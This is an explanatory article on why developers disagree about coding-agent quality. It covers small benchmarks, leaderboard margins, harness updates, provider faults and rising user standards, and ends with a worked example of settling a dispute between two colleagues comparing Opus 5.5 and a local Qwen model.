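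The benchmark has only nine tests, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Hits 100% on SvelteBench*. For each one, the software prompts the model for a web page component written with the Svelte framework, then checks it with automated tests (Svelte Themes, *Svelte Bench*). One task in a later version is to make a counter that starts at zero and has buttons to raise and lower it (Svelte, 2026). The tie shows that both models can usually write small components like this. It is almost no evidence of how well either would find a bug in a large project, which takes many steps and depends on code the model has to discover for itself.

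The nine tests also leave little room for a better model to stand out. Scores near the top mostly rise in steps of 1.1 points, which fits ten attempts at each test, so 93.3% would be 84 passes out of 90. One test, called "inspect", has "known correctness issues", and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed it only 40% of the time. A model with that pass rate on "inspect" and perfect results on the other eight tests would score exactly 93.3%. The published averages don't show whether this happened to either Opus 5.5 or Qwen, so the tie can't be properly interpreted without the results for each test.

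Other rows show that the list is a poor guide to general coding ability. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all score 100%, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 95.6%. If the tie reflected general ability, Opus would also have got worse over several generations, and Haiku 5.5 would be better than Opus 5.5.

A screenshot from a personal benchmark could support the opposite claim. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks* (2026) scores Opus 5 at 95 and a local Qwen 3.8 27B at 51. Neither list gives the right gap for every kind of work.

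Ranks on leaderboards based on votes between two anonymous answers, such as Arena, can make small differences look large. In late August, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1508 points and GLM-5.3-Flash was 30th with 1473, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site. On Arena's chess-style scale, that 35-point difference means that Fable 5 would win only about 55% of their direct comparisons. The much older Opus 4.6 was second, 3 points behind Fable 5 and within the margin of error. These figures are for the overall board, so they describe which answers people like rather than how often an agent fails at coding.

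### Harness updates

Users can also disagree because the agent changed between their tests. Developers release new versions of a coding agent's harness up to 18 times a week, and many harnesses update themselves. Users who notice that an agent has got worse usually blame the model, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026).

One study ran the same open-weight Qwen model in 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness. Each release attempted 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. The pass rate averaged 30.5% and didn't improve significantly over time, but average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest ones. The starting instructions had grown by 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which sent the growing history again.

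Some updates had a sudden effect. Token use rose by 52% between two releases a day apart, while the pass rate stayed at 26%. A user would have noticed that the agent was slower and more expensive, and might easily have concluded that the model had got worse.

It is less clear whether the updates also changed the pass rate. The rate ranged from 23% to 39%, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the swings to the harness because the two runs of each release gave similar results. But those two runs disagreed on about 12% of tasks. At that rate, the best and worst of 35 identical releases would typically differ by about 10 points by chance alone. Some of the 16-point range is probably real, but much of it could be noise. In Liu and Han's test, going back a year in Claude Code releases changed Opus 5's result by no more than one task.

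### New defaults and provider faults

Claude Code did get worse for some users in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the agent sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The harness was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it on every later turn, so the agent forgot why it had made its earlier choices.
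- On April 16, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. One evaluation later showed that this lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't match one another. Anthropic's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The API was unaffected, so a benchmark that ran Opus 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent would not have shown them. As Willison (2026) points out, the complaints had a real cause, but it was in the harness, not the models.

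After April 7, Claude Code defaulted to extra-high effort for Opus 4.7 and high effort for every other model. Anyone who compared Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 without changing the settings was partly comparing two levels of effort.

Faults in a provider's servers can be even harder to recognise. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs from August and September 2025. One sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, to servers meant for much longer contexts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

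About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Later messages from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people got repeated bad answers while their colleagues noticed nothing. Almost no customers who used Sonnet 4 through Google Cloud had this problem. Two programmers could therefore have used the same model in the same week and given accurate but contradictory reports.

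The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (I Like Kill Nerds, 2025) complains that Claude Code "fell off a cliff" and cites Anthropic's statement as confirmation. The faults Anthropic admitted were real, but they can't confirm any one person's experience, because most Claude Code users never had a message misrouted.

These faults can change the apparent gap between a frontier model and a local one. The local agent stays the same if a developer keeps the same copy of Qwen3.8-27B, serving software and harness. A fault at Anthropic would then make Qwen look closer to Claude, even though neither model had changed.

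### When the user's standards rise

Users can also become harder to please. The best evidence comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyzes 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) from May 2023 to August 2024. It includes only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters didn't know which models they were judging and could vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad".

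Voters became less willing to accept either model's answer. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in each of 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

Votes became harsher by 1.71 points a month, and harder questions explain little of this rise. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, it fell only to 1.63 points. A change in who was voting can't explain the rise either, because votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been. Voters weren't any harsher just after seeing a strong model, which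 suggests that their standards rose gradually.

The study covers chatbots rather than coding agents, and it ends in 2024. The records contain no prompts or answers, so the difficulty adjustment relies on labels from a language model. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people wanted better answers or had learned to notice more flaws.

Still, the result is a good reason to distrust comparisons between today's agent and one remembered from last spring. Giving both models the same task on the same day is much safer. Rising standards probably affect large and small models similarly, because the rise was about the same for weak and strong pairs.

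### Explanations without direct evidence

Three other common explanations are plausible, but there seems to be little or no direct evidence for them in coding agents.

Informal comparisons may disagree partly because users have adapted their prompts to the old model. Small changes in wording can affect scores, and Anthropic adjusts Claude Code before each new model because every model behaves a little differently. A user's instructions could need similar changes. Testing this would require comparing both models with the users' old prompts and with prompts rewritten for the new model.

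People may also give a better model harder work. Suppose the old model solves 90% of small tasks and 50% of large ones, and the new model solves 93% and 60%. If a user gives the old model 80 small tasks and 20 large ones, it fails 18 times. If the user then gives the new model 40 small tasks and 60 large ones, it fails about 27 times, although it is better at both kinds. Chen and colleagues found that harder prompts explained very little of the change on Arena, but chatbot users may not behave like programmers who hand over whole projects.

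Selective posting is the third explanation. Of the 100 people who each tried Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on five tasks, the 55 who saw a tie have nothing interesting to report. If only the others post, 40% of them will report that the new model is worse, and nobody will report a tie. Chen and colleagues cite research on product reviews showing that early buyers differ from later ones and that existing ratings influence who posts. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects reports about coding agents.

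### What informal tests do well

Informal testing has advantages. A developer's own tasks are usually private, so a model can't have memorised the answers. The tasks also involve the rules and habits of the project where the agent will work. Specific Labs had to license code from companies to build a benchmark with these qualities, and it has only ten tasks.

Users also find faults that benchmarks miss. In both of Anthropic's incidents, users complained before the company's tests had detected the problem. In 2025, the tests missed it partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could pass a test while still annoying the person watching it work. Anthropic credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples with helping it find the faults. Such examples are much more useful than a general complaint that Claude has got worse.

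Testing a model on real work can also correct a judgment based on reputation. AkitaOnRails' *Testing Open Source and Commercial LLMs* (2026) first put GPT 5.4 in the top group based on a "personal vouch". GPT 5.4 dropped to the second group after a test in which it wrote a chat program that answered the first message but failed on later ones. A test that sent only one message would have missed this fault.

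A small test can be enough to rank two models if one is much better than the other. If each model tried ten tasks like Liu and Han's hard ones, once per task, Opus 5.5 would score higher than Qwen3.8-27B in more than 90% of such tests.

### How to settle a dispute

Suppose Maya tells her colleagues that Opus 5.5 is worse than Opus 5 because it failed 9 of her 30 tasks in November, while Opus 5 failed 5 of 30 in August. She also says that Qwen3.8-27B on her workstation is as good as Opus 5.5, because each solved four of the five tasks she gave them. Tomas disagrees and says Qwen is useless because it couldn't fix a bug that Opus 5.5 fixed immediately. They can settle most of this by asking seven questions.

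1. What did each person count as a failure? In November, Maya included two fixes that passed the tests but that she rewrote because she disliked the style. In August, she counted only failed tests. By the August rule, Opus 5.5 failed 7 tasks, not 9. Tomas's provider also reports a 4% error rate, but that is the share of failed requests, so they ignore it.
2. What else changed between August and November? Maya's logs show that Claude Code had updated itself several times and that her effort setting had gone from extra high to high. Her two months therefore compare different settings as well as different models.
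3. Were the tasks equally hard? In August, 24 of the 30 were small fixes, but in November only 12 were. This alone could explain the extra failures.
4. What happens if both Opus models attempt the same tasks? Maya restores the projects to their state before each November task and runs both models in one release of Claude Code at the same effort. Opus 5.5 passes 24 and Opus 5 passes 22. Opus 5.5 alone passes four tasks and Opus 5 alone passes two, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.69). Maya has no evidence that the new model is worse, and Tomas has very little that it is better.
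5. Does Qwen still match Opus 5.5 on more tasks? All five of Maya's original tasks were small fixes. On the full set of 30, Qwen passes 15. Opus 5.5 alone passes 11 tasks and Qwen alone passes two, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02).
6. Did Tomas's test fail because of Qwen or because of its host? The raw replies show that Qwen wrote valid tool calls and that the host's parser rejected them. On a working server, Qwen fixes the bug in two of five attempts. It can do the task, but Tomas wouldn't want to depend on it.
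7. Would a more precise answer change what they buy? If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cost about the same to run, Maya can use either one without testing thousands more tasks. Choosing Qwen over Opus 5.5 would mean about nine more failures in every 30 tasks like these, so she needs to find out how long those failures take to repair.
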